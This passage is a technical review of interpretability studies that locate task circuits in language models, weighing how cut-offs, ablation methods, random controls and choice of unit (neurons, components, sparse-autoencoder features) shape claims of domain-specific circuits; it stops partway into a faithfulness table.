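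Han and colleagues offer two explanations for the falling ratio. Wider circuits include weakly scored neurons that serve many tasks, and some convergence is "mathematically expected" because the overlap of any two sets from a finite pool approaches 100 per cent as the sets grow. The mathematical effect is small at these sizes. At the 5 per cent cut-off, subtracting the overlap expected by chance leaves 11.5 and 7.6 per cent, which raises the ratio only from 1.4 to 1.5. This correction is rough because Jaccard values aren't strictly additive. If all circuits came from the same half of the neurons, chance overlap would be 5.3 per cent and the corrected ratio would be 1.8.

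Chance alone could explain the fall from 4.3 only if all circuits came from the same 30 per cent or so of the neurons. That is conceivable, since high scores concentrate in certain layers, but the same pool would give a corrected ratio of only 2.7 at 1 per cent, so it would not account for the fall already visible there. Convergence also cannot explain why within-domain overlap drops from 12.9 to 9.8 per cent between the 0.1 and 1 per cent cut-offs, because larger random sets always overlap more. The neurons ranked just below the top 0.1 per cent must be less consistent between related tasks than those above them, which supports the explanation that specialised neurons sit near the top of the ranking.

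### From shared neurons to shared function

Overlap alone, whether high or low, does not show whether two circuits share a function. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), an earlier comparison of ten tasks in five models, reports little overlap even between circuits for different grammatical tasks. Yet when the researchers tested how well one task's circuit could perform another task, grammatical tasks did separate from tasks such as reasoning and fact retrieval.

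Han and colleagues tested the neurons' function by ablating those selected for one task (the source) while the model performed another (the target). Suppose the source is addition and the target is division. The model reads "666 / 18 =", but its addition neurons take the activations they would have on "486 / 18 =". If division also depends on the information those neurons carry, the model may prefer 27 to the correct 37. If the target is instead subject–verb agreement, the addition neurons take their activations from the sentence with the other grammatical number. If the two domains use separate neurons, the model's choice of verb should stay mostly the same.

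At the 0.1 per cent cut-off, ablating neurons from another task in the same domain lowered accuracy by an average of 23.5 percentage points across the six models, compared with 2.7 points for neurons from a different domain. Depending on the model, the drop ranged from 18.2 to 26.4 points within a domain and from 2.1 to 3.8 points across domains.

The results differ more between domains than between models. The within-domain drop was 32.0 points in formal reasoning, 20.4 in language, 16.0 in physical reasoning and 7.9 in social reasoning. Ablating social neurons lowered performance on tasks in other domains by 2.0 points, and ablating other domains' neurons lowered performance on social tasks by 3.7. Neither drop was statistically significantly different from the 7.9-point within-domain drop (p = 0.07 and 0.15), so the causal evidence for a separate social domain is weak even at the main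 cut-off.

### The effect of a looser cut-off

Han and colleagues varied the ablation cut-off in one model, Qwen2.5-32B. The cross-domain figures below come from ablating one domain's neurons and testing all other domains. Testing in the opposite direction gave almost the same results.

| Cut-off | Neurons ablated | Drop, same domain | Drop, different domains | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
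| 0.05% | 885 | 15.0 | 1.16 | 12.9 | 13.8 |
| 0.1% | 1,769 | 18.3 | 2.04 | 9.0 | 16.3 |
| 1% | 17,695 | 29.0 | 6.20 | 4.7 | 22.8 |
| 5% | 88,474 | 43.0 | 16.64 | 2.6 | 26.4 |

As the cut-off loosens, the ratio measure of the effect falls to a fifth of its first value, while the difference measure nearly doubles. Han and colleagues conclude from the ratio that a wider circuit dilutes the contrast between domains. A reader looking only at the difference could conclude that a wider circuit makes the contrast clearer.

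The ratio is the better measure of how selective a set of neurons is. Ablating the 885 neurons at the strictest cut-off does thirteen times as much damage inside their domain as outside it. The difference is the better measure of how much more the domain loses than other tasks when the set is ablated, and it is greater for the larger sets. The ratio is also more sensitive to small changes in the cross-domain drop. If that drop had been half a point lower at 0.05 per cent, the ratio would have been about 23 instead of 12.9, while the difference would have moved only from 13.8 to 14.3.

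The difference cannot keep growing as more neurons are added. If both circuits contained every neuron in the model, ablating either one would be the same intervention, so the ratio would be 1 and the difference 0. A rule that selects only neurons with positive scores would stop before that point. At 5 per cent the difference is still rising, and the data don't show where it would start to fall.

### Two averages for the same model

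For Qwen2.5-32B at the 0.1 per cent cut-off, Han and colleagues report a within-domain drop of 18.3 points in their comparison of cut-offs but 24.0 points in their comparison of models. The two figures appear to differ because they were averaged differently. In a separate breakdown, the model's drops in the four domains are 32.9, 19.6, 14.9 and 5.6 points, and their plain average is 18.25.

Averaging over pairs of tasks gives formal reasoning far more weight, because its 20 tasks form 190 of the 290 within-domain pairs. With all 46 tasks, this average would be 26.0 points. But Qwen2.5-32B failed the accuracy filter on at least one task, multiplying and dividing three numbers written in words, which only Qwen2.5-72B passed. If Qwen2.5-32B passed 16 or 17 of the 20 formal tasks and every task in the other domains, the average would be about 24 points.

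The cross-domain figures support this reading. Testing each domain's neurons on all other domains covers the same pairs of tasks as testing all other domains' neurons on each domain, so an average over pairs would be the same in both directions. The published values at 0.1 per cent are 2.04 and 2.20, which is possible only if Han and colleagues averaged within each domain before combining the domains. This choice affects the ratio, which is 9.0 with equal weight for each domain and 11.4 in the comparison of models.

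### What each band of neurons adds

Each circuit in the sweep contains all the stricter ones, so the 885 highest-ranked neurons are ablated at all four cut-offs. Subtracting each row from the next gives the extra damage when the next group of neurons in the ranking is also ablated.

| Band of the ranking | Neurons in the band | Extra drop, same domain | Extra drop, different domains | Ratio | Extra same-domain drop per 1,000 neurons |
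|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 885 | 15.0 | 1.16 | 12.9 | 17.0 |
| 0.05% to 0.1% | 885 | 3.3 | 0.88 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 15,925 | 10.7 | 4.16 | 2.6 | 0.67 |
| 1% to 5% | 70,779 | 14.0 | 10.44 | 1.3 | 0.20 |

Selectivity falls much faster along the ranking than the cumulative ratio does. At the main cut-off of 0.1 per cent, the whole circuit's ratio is 9.0, but the damage added by its lower-ranked half has a ratio of only 3.8. The neurons added in the last band harm other domains almost as much as their own. Because they still harm their own slightly more, the difference between own-domain and other-domain damage keeps growing while the ratio falls.

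Part of this decline may come from the limits of the accuracy scale. When the model already fails many of a task's items, it has fewer left to lose, and this affects tasks in the same domain first. If the untouched model answers all retained items correctly, as the filter implies, accuracy on tasks in the same domain is 71.0 per cent after the 1 per cent ablation. The last band then removes 14.0 of the remaining 71.0 points, or 20 per cent, compared with 11 per cent of the remaining accuracy on tasks in other domains. Calculated this way, the ratios for the four bands are 12.9, 4.4, 3.1 and 1.8, which is a slightly gentler decline but follows the same course.

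The increments also depend on the order of ablation, because each one measures the damage a band adds after all higher-ranked neurons have been ablated. Ablating only the band from 1 to 5 per cent could do less damage, if the top neurons can perform the task without it, or more, if the two groups normally compensate for each other. Han and colleagues did not ablate any band on its own.

### Counterfactual, mean and zero ablation

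All the drops so far come from counterfactual ablation. Han and colleagues also tried the other two ablation methods on Qwen2.5-32B at the 0.1 per cent cut-off. Each cell shows the drop on tasks in the same domain, then the drop on tasks in other domains.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
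| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

In formal reasoning, ablating the same neurons lowers the model's score by 32.9 points under counterfactual ablation, but by only 8.0 under mean ablation and 6.2 under zero ablation. Zero ablation does more within-domain damage than mean ablation in language and physical reasoning, and less in the other two domains. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that zero and mean ablation had similar effects, although it tested attention heads rather than neurons. Disabling five heads that Llama-3.1-8B uses for mathematical word problems lowered its score on those problems by about 41 per cent under zero ablation and 36 per cent under mean ablation.

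Averaged over the four domains, the ratio is between 7 and 9 for all three ablation methods, but the difference is 16.2 points for counterfactual, 3.9 for mean and 4.3 for zero ablation. The 0.1 per cent circuits would therefore meet a fixed standard such as "at least 10 points more damage within the domain" under counterfactual ablation but not under the other two methods. Changing the cut-off affects the ratio more than the difference, with a fivefold change in the first and a twofold change in the second.

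For single domains, the ratio can also depend on the method. In language it is 49 under counterfactual ablation but 10 and 12 under the other two methods. Counterfactual ablation changes a neuron only as far as its activation differs between the target task's two inputs, so it doesn't change a neuron that helps the model read any prompt and is equally active on both inputs. Mean and zero ablation do change such a neuron. This could be why ablating language neurons harms other domains slightly more under those two methods, although it harms language tasks much less. The evidence for this is weak because the cross-domain drops are all below one point. Still, because counterfactual ablation tests whether neurons carry the information that distinguishes the two answers, it can miss neurons that the target task depends on in other ways.

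Han and colleagues compared ablation methods only at the 0.1 per cent cut-off, and compared cut-offs only with counterfactual ablation. Their results therefore do not show whether the ratio would fall in the same way under mean or zero ablation.

### Random neurons as a control

Han and colleagues report no ablations of randomly chosen neurons and instead use the circuits from other domains as the control. This comparison is demanding in one respect, because those neurons all matter to some task, but it does not show what causes the cross-domain drop. At the 5 per cent cut-off, ablating another domain's neurons lowers a task's score by 16.64 points. If ablating 88,474 random neurons would lower it by about as much, the drop reflects only the size of the intervention. If ablating random neurons would lower it by 2 points, most of the drop comes from neurons that serve several domains, and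 the model is less modular than the strict cut-offs suggest. A matched random control like that of Li and Subramani would distinguish these cases.

Two members of the same team had included a random control in earlier work on grammar. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) studied seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters and 67 grammatical phenomena. Their units were single coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons. For each phenomenon, they selected the units whose activation strength differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, set them to zero and tested the model on new sentence pairs of the same kind. They then repeated the test with random units set to zero instead.

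| Share of units set to zero | Drop, selected units | Drop, random units | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

Here the difference between the selected and random units rises between the 0.5 and 1 per cent cut-offs, then falls by more than half at 5 per cent. From 1 to 5 per cent, the drop from ablating selected units grows by 7.6 points, while the drop from ablating random units grows by 11.0. At 5 per cent, ablating almost any units would have produced most of the drop seen with the selected ones.

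This can't give the missing baseline for Qwen2.5-32B. Many layers read from and write to each coordinate of the residual stream, so zeroing 5 per cent of coordinates probably does more harm than altering 5 per cent of MLP neurons. But it does show how quickly the damage from ablating random units can catch up with the damage from ablating selected ones, within the range of cut-offs that Han and colleagues used. The baseline also depends on the replacement value. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced the activations of the top 1 per cent with a single mean shared by all units, rather than each unit's own mean, scores dropped 7.88 points for selected units and 5.82 for random ones, a gap of 2.1 points instead of 5.9.

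Some selection methods do no better than choosing units at random. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested eleven language models, including four of the six in Han and colleagues. They looked for "social" units by contrasting stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs, and for "mathematical" units by contrasting hard with easy arithmetic. Setting the top 1 per cent to zero did not lower accuracy significantly more than setting random units to zero. On three tests of social reasoning, removing the mathematical units did more harm than removing the social ones, the opposite of what we would expect if the two domains relied on separate units. The units were again outputs of whole layers, and they were ranked by activation instead of attribution. Since the models in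 the two studies overlap, the selection method, the type of unit and the tests are more likely than the models to explain the conflicting results.

The number of random neurons that must be ablated before performance drops varies widely between experiments. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) masked between 5 and 100 neurons in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, choosing those with the strongest activation on tasks such as judging toxicity. Masking ten of them lowered performance on the task but barely affected science questions, and masking ten random neurons had little effect on either. Masking thirty or more neurons, whether selected or random, substantially lowered accuracy on the science questions, so the study used ten. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) had to ablate close to 10 per cent of all neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at random before accuracy on four benchmarks fell to zero. Complete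 collapse is a much stricter criterion than a substantial loss, and the models differ, but the results are still too far apart to justify reusing a random baseline from another experiment.

### Related tasks, small models and a single sweep

Han and colleagues also did not test tasks after ablating their own neurons, so there is no figure for the largest drop one could expect. A within-domain drop of 18.3 points would be about three-quarters of that figure if it were 25 points, but less than a quarter if it were 80. They did not separate the neurons that two tasks share from the rest of each circuit. Ablating only the unshared neurons would show how much of the damage comes from the overlap.

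Some tasks within a domain are close variants of each other. The arithmetic tasks include the same kind of addition in digits and in words, and three of the eight language tasks test agreement between a determiner and a noun. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that two determiner–noun tasks shared 86 per cent of their selected units, while tasks within some other grammatical categories shared few. The average for a whole domain can therefore depend heavily on a few near-duplicates.

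Han and colleagues checked whether similar wording could explain the overlap. They grouped the tasks by neuron overlap and measured how well the groups matched the four domains, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. These groups scored 0.78, while groups based on the prompts' wording or meaning scored between 0.04 and 0.39. Shared vocabulary is therefore an unlikely explanation for the domains as a whole, but a few closely related tasks could still be raising the averages.

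Han and colleagues also applied the procedure to GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but fails most of the others. Its within-domain overlap was 2.7 times its cross-domain overlap, but only 1.6 times when the language tasks were excluded. They take this as evidence that the division appears only where a model can solve the tasks. The comparison uses the same percentage for each model, but 0.1 per cent of GPT-2 small is only 37 neurons, so a single shared neuron changes the Jaccard overlap by more than a percentage point. GPT-2's ratio of 2.7 is also higher than the large models' averages of 2.1 and 1.4 at the looser cut-offs. The contrast between weak and strong models holds at equal percentages but could reverse if either side used a different cut-off.

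The ablation sweep covers only one model. Its ratio in the comparison at 0.1 per cent was 11.4, near the top of the range of 6.1 to 12.3 across models. In Mistral-Small-24B, which had the lowest ratio, looser cut-offs might remove most of the contrast, or the ratio might fall more slowly from its lower starting point. Models can differ a great deal in such tests. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that zeroing the top 1 per cent of units lowered one model's score by 0.8 points and another's by 20.9.

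Han and colleagues also give a free-text example, in which they set the top 5 per cent of a domain's neurons to zero to make the effect visible in a single answer. They asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. Without its language neurons, the model got the physics right but made grammatical errors. Without its physical-reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatical sentences but drew wrong conclusions. This is only one prompt, tested at the cut-off where the measured selectivity was lowest.

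## Circuits built from single examples, where two thresholds interact

Han and colleagues add up each neuron's scores over a whole task and apply a single cut-off to the combined ranking. Li and Subramani instead build a circuit for each example from the top K per cent of neurons, then keep only the neurons that appear in at least P per cent of these circuits. They vary K from 1 to 30 and P from 50 to 100. They also apply both cut-offs to whole components, so their study shows how far the results depend on the choice of unit as well as on the cut-offs.

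### Six tasks and three measures

Li and Subramani build each circuit from 1,000 examples and measure accuracy on 200 others. They test Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3 4B. An instruction-tuned model starts from the weights of its base model, so the five models amount to three independently trained networks.

In Addition, the model adds two-digit numbers. In Boolean Logic, it evaluates expressions such as "true and (false or true)". In indirect object identification (IOI), it completes sentences such as "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to" with the name that appears only once, in this case Frodo. The other three tasks are multiple-choice. CopyColors has questions about the colour of an object described in the prompt, and ARC Easy and ARC Challenge have school science questions.

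For the multiple-choice tasks, the alternative input has the same question with the answers in a different order. A neuron that helps the model recall the relevant science should have similar activations on both inputs, and therefore a score near zero. So the ARC circuits probably reflect how the model finds the letter of the right answer more than how it recalls the science.

To measure how much of each example's circuit ends up in the task circuit, Li and Subramani define

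**reuse = average over examples of (neurons in both the example's circuit and the task circuit) ÷ (neurons in the example's circuit)**

Their other two measures are necessity, which compares the task circuit with a random control of the same size, and the specificity gap, which compares it with the other tasks' circuits. They ablate by setting activations to zero, except where they repeat the tests with averages.

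### A worked example with four prompts

Suppose a task has only four prompts, and these are the five highest-ranked neurons for each.

| Prompt | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | E | B | M | C |
| 2 | F | A | B | M | D |
| 3 | A | G | C | M | B |
| 4 | H | A | D | M | C |

If each single-example circuit has five neurons and P is 75, a neuron must appear in at least three of the four circuits, as A, B, C and M do. These account for four of the five neurons for prompts 1 and 3, and three of the five for prompts 2 and 4, so reuse is the average of 80, 60, 80 and 60 per cent, or 70 per cent. The other combinations give the following circuits.

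| Neurons kept per prompt | P = 50 | P = 75 | P = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top three | A, B (reuse 50%) | A (33%) | A (33%) |
| Top five | A, B, C, D, M (80%) | A, B, C, M (70%) | A, M (40%) |

Neuron M never ranks higher than fourth on any prompt. With three neurons kept per prompt, it can't enter the task circuit at any value of P, but with five it enters even at P = 100. Neurons E, F, G and H each rank first or second on one prompt and enter none of these circuits. A consensus rule favours neurons that are moderately important to every prompt over neurons that are decisive for a single prompt, and a larger K strengthens this bias.

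### Neuron circuits as the consensus threshold rises

Few of the neurons in an example's circuit recur across the task. At K = 10 and P = 50, median reuse across all models and tasks is 3.9 per cent with EAP-IG scores and 4.5 per cent with RelP, so about 95 per cent of a typical example's circuit lies outside the task circuit. Raising P to 75 shrinks the task circuits by a factor of five to ten and lowers reuse to below 2 per cent. At P = 85, reuse is close to zero.

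These percentages are small, but they are higher than chance would produce. If the 10 per cent of neurons in each circuit were chosen at random, a neuron would appear in about 100 of the 1,000 circuits, give or take 10 or so, and practically never in 500. But on a typical task, hundreds or thousands of neurons pass the 500-circuit threshold.

The recurring neurons also affect the answer. Necessity at P = 50 is about 51 points, meaning that ablating the task circuit removes about half of the model's original accuracy beyond what ablating the random control removes. At P = 85 it is between 5 and 19 points. The stricter circuits are much smaller, and an empty circuit has a necessity of zero whatever the task, so we cannot conclude from the lower necessity that neurons found in 85 per cent of examples matter less than neurons found in 50 per cent. Comparing the two groups would require ablating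 equal numbers of neurons from each, which Li and Subramani did not do.

Necessity is low for two tasks, Boolean Logic and IOI, even at P = 50. Boolean Logic has only two possible answers, and Gemma 2 2B answers just 51 per cent of the items correctly, so ablation has little accuracy to remove. For IOI, the explanation concerns the consensus rule.

Li and Subramani use P = 50 for their main results because it is the only threshold they tried at which neuron reuse is above zero for most combinations of model and task. This practical reason doesn't show that half is the right share. According to *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, the correct circuit for a set of prompts is undefined. In the worked example, {A, M} accurately lists the neurons that matter on every prompt, and {A, B, C, D, M} accurately lists those that matter on at least half.

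### What the cut per example does

K greatly affects circuit size, and the effect differs between tasks. The table shows approximate sizes for Llama 3.2 3B at P = 50, with EAP-IG scores.

| K | Neurons per example | Addition | ARC Challenge | ARC Easy | Boolean Logic | IOI | CopyColors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,294 | 304 | 28 | 56 | 295 | 130 | 547 |
| 5 | 11,469 | 625 | 81 | 171 | 1,081 | 670 | 2,876 |
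| 10 | 22,938 | 916 | 200 | 384 | 2,734 | 1,553 | 6,767 |
| 20 | 45,875 | 1,627 | 1,192 | 2,073 | 10,484 | 4,649 | 19,934 |

Doubling K from 10 to 20 makes the Addition circuit 1.8 times as large and the ARC Challenge circuit 6 times as large. With the thresholds fixed at K = 10 and P = 50, the largest circuit is still 34 times the size of the smallest.

The circuit sizes suggest that so few neurons recur partly because K = 10 is too loose. If only a few hundred neurons matter to an answer, the other 22,000 in the circuit have small scores and could easily change from one example to the next. A stricter K should then raise reuse. Reuse can be estimated from the ratio of the task circuit's size to that of a single-example circuit. Each neuron in the task circuit appears in at least half of the single-example circuits, so reuse must lie between half this ratio and the full ratio. For Addition,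 this gives 7 to 13 per cent at K = 1 and 2 to 4 per cent at K = 10, which fits the explanation. For ARC Challenge, reuse is at most 1.2 per cent even at K = 1. The highest-scoring neurons for one science question are mostly different from those for the next, so a stricter K would not make this circuit consistent.

Specificity declines as K grows. Between K = 10 and K = 30, the average gap falls from 29.4 to 18.1 points with EAP-IG and from 26.8 to 14.8 with RelP. At K = 30, the circuits for IOI, Boolean Logic and CopyColors in Llama 3.2 3B contain about 5, 12 and 18 per cent of all neurons. Han and colleagues' difference in points was still rising at their loosest cut-off, 5 per cent of neurons. The decline here shows that such a difference can fall once circuits are large enough, although the two studies used different models and ablation methods.

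### Unequal circuits and the specificity gap

Li and Subramani match the random control to the size of the circuit, but the specificity gap compares circuits of whatever size the two thresholds produce, so it can overstate specificity for some tasks and understate it for others. In Gemma 2 2B, the CopyColors circuit has about 6,900 neurons and the other tasks' circuits average about 1,200, so part of its gap may reflect a larger ablation. The ARC Challenge circuit has only about 170 neurons, while the other tasks' circuits average nearly 2,600. Ablating the ARC Challenge circuit still lowers accuracy on that task by more than half, while ablating another task's circuit lowers it by less than a third. Because the ARC Challenge circuit does more damage than circuits averaging fifteen times its size, the result is stronger evidence of specificity than the gap in points suggests.

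A difference in size between two circuits also limits their Jaccard overlap. Across models, neuron circuits for different tasks overlap by at most 0.19, except for the two ARC tasks, which overlap by 0.35 to 0.56. But in Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for ARC Challenge and CopyColors could not overlap by more than 0.03 even if the larger contained all of the smaller.

As a share of the smaller circuit, the overlap is larger than the low Jaccard values suggest. The other five tasks' circuits each contain, on average, 74 of the 200 ARC Challenge neurons. ARC Easy accounts for some of this, but even if it shared all 200, the other four tasks would still share an average of about 42, or a fifth of the circuit. Random circuits of the same sizes would share fewer than three. Neurons that recur in one task are therefore much more likely than others to recur in unrelated tasks.

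### Whole components under the same cuts

The results are almost reversed when the units are attention heads and MLP blocks. The table shows medians for reuse and means for the other two measures, at K = 10 and P = 50.

| Unit and score | Reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
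| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |

Examples of the same task share most of their components, but ablating a task's own component circuit does hardly more damage than ablating another task's. Even under stricter consensus thresholds, component reuse with EAP-IG averages 60.8 per cent at P = 85 and 38.5 per cent at P = 100, where a component must appear in all 1,000 examples.

Much of this follows from which components the ranking selects. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of them MLP blocks, and K = 10 keeps 24 per example. Nearly all of those 24 are MLP blocks, as the averages for Addition with EAP-IG show.

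| K | Gemma 2 2B: heads | Gemma 2 2B: MLP blocks | Llama 3.2 3B: heads | Llama 3.2 3B: MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 23.7 | 42.0 | 28.0 |
| 20 | 21.2 | 25.8 | 112.0 | 28.0 |
| 30 | 45.1 | 25.9 | 182.0 | 28.0 |

Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 22, giving a Jaccard overlap of about 0.85 or more. Circuits for two examples or two tasks would overlap that much even if the model used its MLP blocks quite differently for each. Ablating such a circuit also switches off more than 90% of the model's neurons, so it is unsurprising that the damage is much the same whichever task the circuit came from.

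Once a circuit contains all the MLP blocks, raising K can only add heads. The Addition circuit in Llama 3.2 3B reaches that point by K = 10, and by K = 30 nearly nine in ten of its components are heads. Component circuits at K = 10 and K = 30 can therefore differ in their mix of heads and MLP blocks as well as in size. Neuron circuits can't differ in this way because neurons are all the same type.

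The random control is also less reliable for components. Li and Subramani match its total size and its number of heads and MLP blocks to the circuit's. But when the Addition circuit includes all 28 MLP blocks of Llama 3.2 3B, none are left for the control, and in Gemma 2 2B only two are left to match the circuit's 24. Such circuits have no properly matched control, so the average necessity of 0.56 is hard to interpret.

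Component circuits are specific under some settings. At K = 1, where a circuit has 2 to 12 components, the Addition circuit is specific in most models, but the contrast disappears from K = 5 upwards with few exceptions. RelP's average gap of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, whose gaps are 13.1 and 13.7 points. The other three models range from −1.0 to 1.1. RelP selects fewer MLP blocks in the Gemma models than EAP-IG does, which may be why a difference between tasks remains there.

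Li and Subramani also tested whether the components that two circuits do not share have task-specific effects. At P = 100, they split each pair of circuits into a shared part and two exclusive parts. Ablating the shared part did the most damage. Ablating the part exclusive to the task being tested did no more damage than ablating a matched random set of components, except for Addition.

### A null result for indirect object identification

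Circuits can be built from features as well as from neurons or components. Features are directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They often have a clearer meaning than neurons. Li and Subramani built feature circuits for Gemma 2 2B from published autoencoders with 425,984 features in total. A feature gets a nonzero score only if its activation differs between the original and the alternative input, so they took the top K per cent of the features that meet this condition. Each example has between about 10,700 and 31,100 of them.

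For IOI, 256 features pass the consensus threshold at K = 10 and P = 50. They cover 22 per cent of an average example's circuit, one of the higher figures among the tasks. Setting all 256 to zero leaves the model's accuracy at 1.00. Taken alone, this result would suggest that the attribution scores do not identify any features that matter for IOI.

Li and Subramani then ablated each example's own top 10 per cent of features, without a consensus rule. The log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20 nats (units of the natural logarithm). A fall of 12 nats divides a probability by about 160,000. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, which is the same in every example, while the features that select the name differ between examples. The shared features are thus like neuron M in the worked example, and the features that select the name are like E, F,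 G and H.

This explanation is plausible, but the two ablations differ in more than the consensus rule. An example's own top 10 per cent has at least 1,070 features, more than four times as many as the shared set. Li and Subramani also report one effect as log-probability and the other as accuracy, which stays at 1.00 as long as the right name remains the most probable token. Ablating each example's own top 256 features and measuring both results on one scale would isolate the effect of the consensus rule. The result still shows that a task circuit can have zero necessity while single-example circuits have very large effects.

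Across the six tasks, feature circuits resemble neuron circuits. The gaps in this table are percentages of the untouched model's accuracy, not points.

| Unit in Gemma 2 2B (EAP-IG, K = 10, P = 50) | Reuse | Specificity gap | Units in an average circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | 91–100% on every task | −0.2% | about 23 |
| Neurons | 9.4% on average | 29.7% | 2,242 |
| Features | 17.3% on average | 28.3% | 226 |

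The feature circuits have a tenth as many units as the neuron circuits and similar necessity and specificity. Their higher average reuse comes mostly from Addition, where reuse is 41 per cent for features and 4 per cent for neurons. Reuse falls quickly as P rises, to no more than 8.4 per cent on any task at P = 75. A dictionary four times as large gave the same reuse on IOI and CopyColors and slightly less on Addition. The comparison covers one model, and the autoencoders miss part of its activations, up to 53 per cent of the variance in one layer. Li and Subramani keep that missing part fixed when they ablate, so any information it carries remains.

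### Two scoring methods, two replacement values

EAP-IG and RelP lead to similar conclusions from largely different circuits. For the same task in the same model, at K = 10 and P = 50, their circuits have an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. If the circuits were the same size, an overlap of 0.16 would mean that each shared 28 per cent of its neurons with the other. Addition is the only task for which the two methods' neuron circuits overlap by more than 0.3. The choice of method affects which components are selected more than the choice of task does, since the EAP-IG component circuits of two different tasks overlap by 0.56.

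Part of the disagreement comes from how the methods treat signs and how large their circuits are. For components, EAP-IG adds up absolute edge scores and so includes components that work against the right answer, whereas RelP uses signed scores. For neurons, both methods use signed scores, but their circuits can differ in size. In Llama 3.2 3B, the ARC Challenge circuit has about 200 neurons with EAP-IG and 485 with RelP, which alone limits their overlap to 0.41. The remaining disagreement must come from which neurons the methods rank highly. The claim that neuron circuits are more specific than component circuits holds under both methods, but a claim that a particular neuron belongs to the Boolean Logic circuit may hold under only one.

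The replacement value makes less difference. With mean ablation, the average necessity of neuron circuits stays at 0.49 for EAP-IG and falls from 0.50 to 0.45 for RelP. The specificity gap rises from 29.4 to 36.1 points for EAP-IG and from 26.8 to 30.7 for RelP. The gaps for components remain small, at 1.6 and 6.9 points. The largest changes are in the RelP neuron circuits of the two Llama models, whose necessity drops from just under 0.5 to 0.39 and 0.36. Li and Subramani did not try counterfactual ablation, which gave different results from the other two methods in Han and colleagues' comparison.

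### Shared parts as real reuse

A low specificity gap is a defect only if each task should have its own circuit. Li and Subramani suggest that training may instead lead models to develop general operations, such as retrieving a word from earlier in the text, and to use them in many tasks. The overlap between circuits would then reflect how the model works. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) treat it as a fundamental question how far networks perform complex tasks by combining subnetworks that implement such reusable functions. In an earlier comparison that Li and Subramani discuss, Merullo and colleagues found that the circuits for IOI and a task about coloured objects in GPT-2 Medium shared 78 per cent of their attention heads. Merullo and colleagues took this as a sign of a shared algorithm, since both tasks require copying a word from the context. Li and Subramani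 find comparable overlap between tasks with no obvious common algorithm, such as Addition and ARC, which makes a shared algorithm less convincing as a general explanation.

The components that all six tasks share in Llama 3.2 3B are mostly MLP blocks, but they include three attention heads. One of these heads directs about three-quarters of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern that probably has little to do with any task. Another directs 74 per cent of its attention to the body of the prompt, a higher share than 99.9 per cent of the model's heads. On the Addition task, it directs 34 per cent of its attention to the digits, and on the IOI task, it directs 47 per cent to the names. This head seems to perform the same operation in different tasks, finding the words or numbers that matter. The evidence for this is a few attention patterns on 16 prompts per task,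 and it doesn't cover the MLP blocks.

Sun, in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, defines circuit stability as a model's ability to apply the same circuit across different inputs, and reports that it can predict aspects of how well the model generalises. Li and Subramani tracked reuse through the training of OLMo-2-1B, for component circuits with K = 10 and P = 95. Reuse peaked at 44 to 67 per cent within the first 32 billion tokens, when the model was still close to chance on most of the tasks, and then declined. Reuse by this measure can therefore be high before a model has learned the task, which makes it a poor sign of competence when used alone. This does not contradict Sun's result, because the two studies measure consistency differently.

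Li and Subramani note that their tasks have short answers and do not require several steps, and that their five models have at most about 4 billion parameters. A larger model might have enough capacity to give each task a circuit that is stable across examples and distinct from other tasks' circuits. Han and colleagues use models large enough to test this, but they sum the scores over all pairs before applying the cut-off, so they have no single-example circuits to compare.

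## How much behaviour a circuit keeps as neurons are added

Li and Subramani remove a circuit and measure what the model loses. In a sufficiency test, the researcher instead keeps the top-ranked neurons, ablates all the others and measures how much of the behaviour remains. Repeating the test with more neurons each time (say 10, then 50, then 200) gives a curve that shows how much of the behaviour each cut-off retains.

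### The faithfulness formula

The height of the curve is the circuit's faithfulness:

**faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) ÷ (full model − empty circuit)**

Each term is a value of the same metric, usually the logit difference averaged over many inputs. The empty circuit is the model with every unit under study ablated. Even then, the model may give the right answer a slightly higher logit than the wrong one. Subtracting the empty circuit's value removes this difference from the circuit's score. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.0 and ablating every neuron leaves 0.2.

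| Neurons kept | Logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0 |
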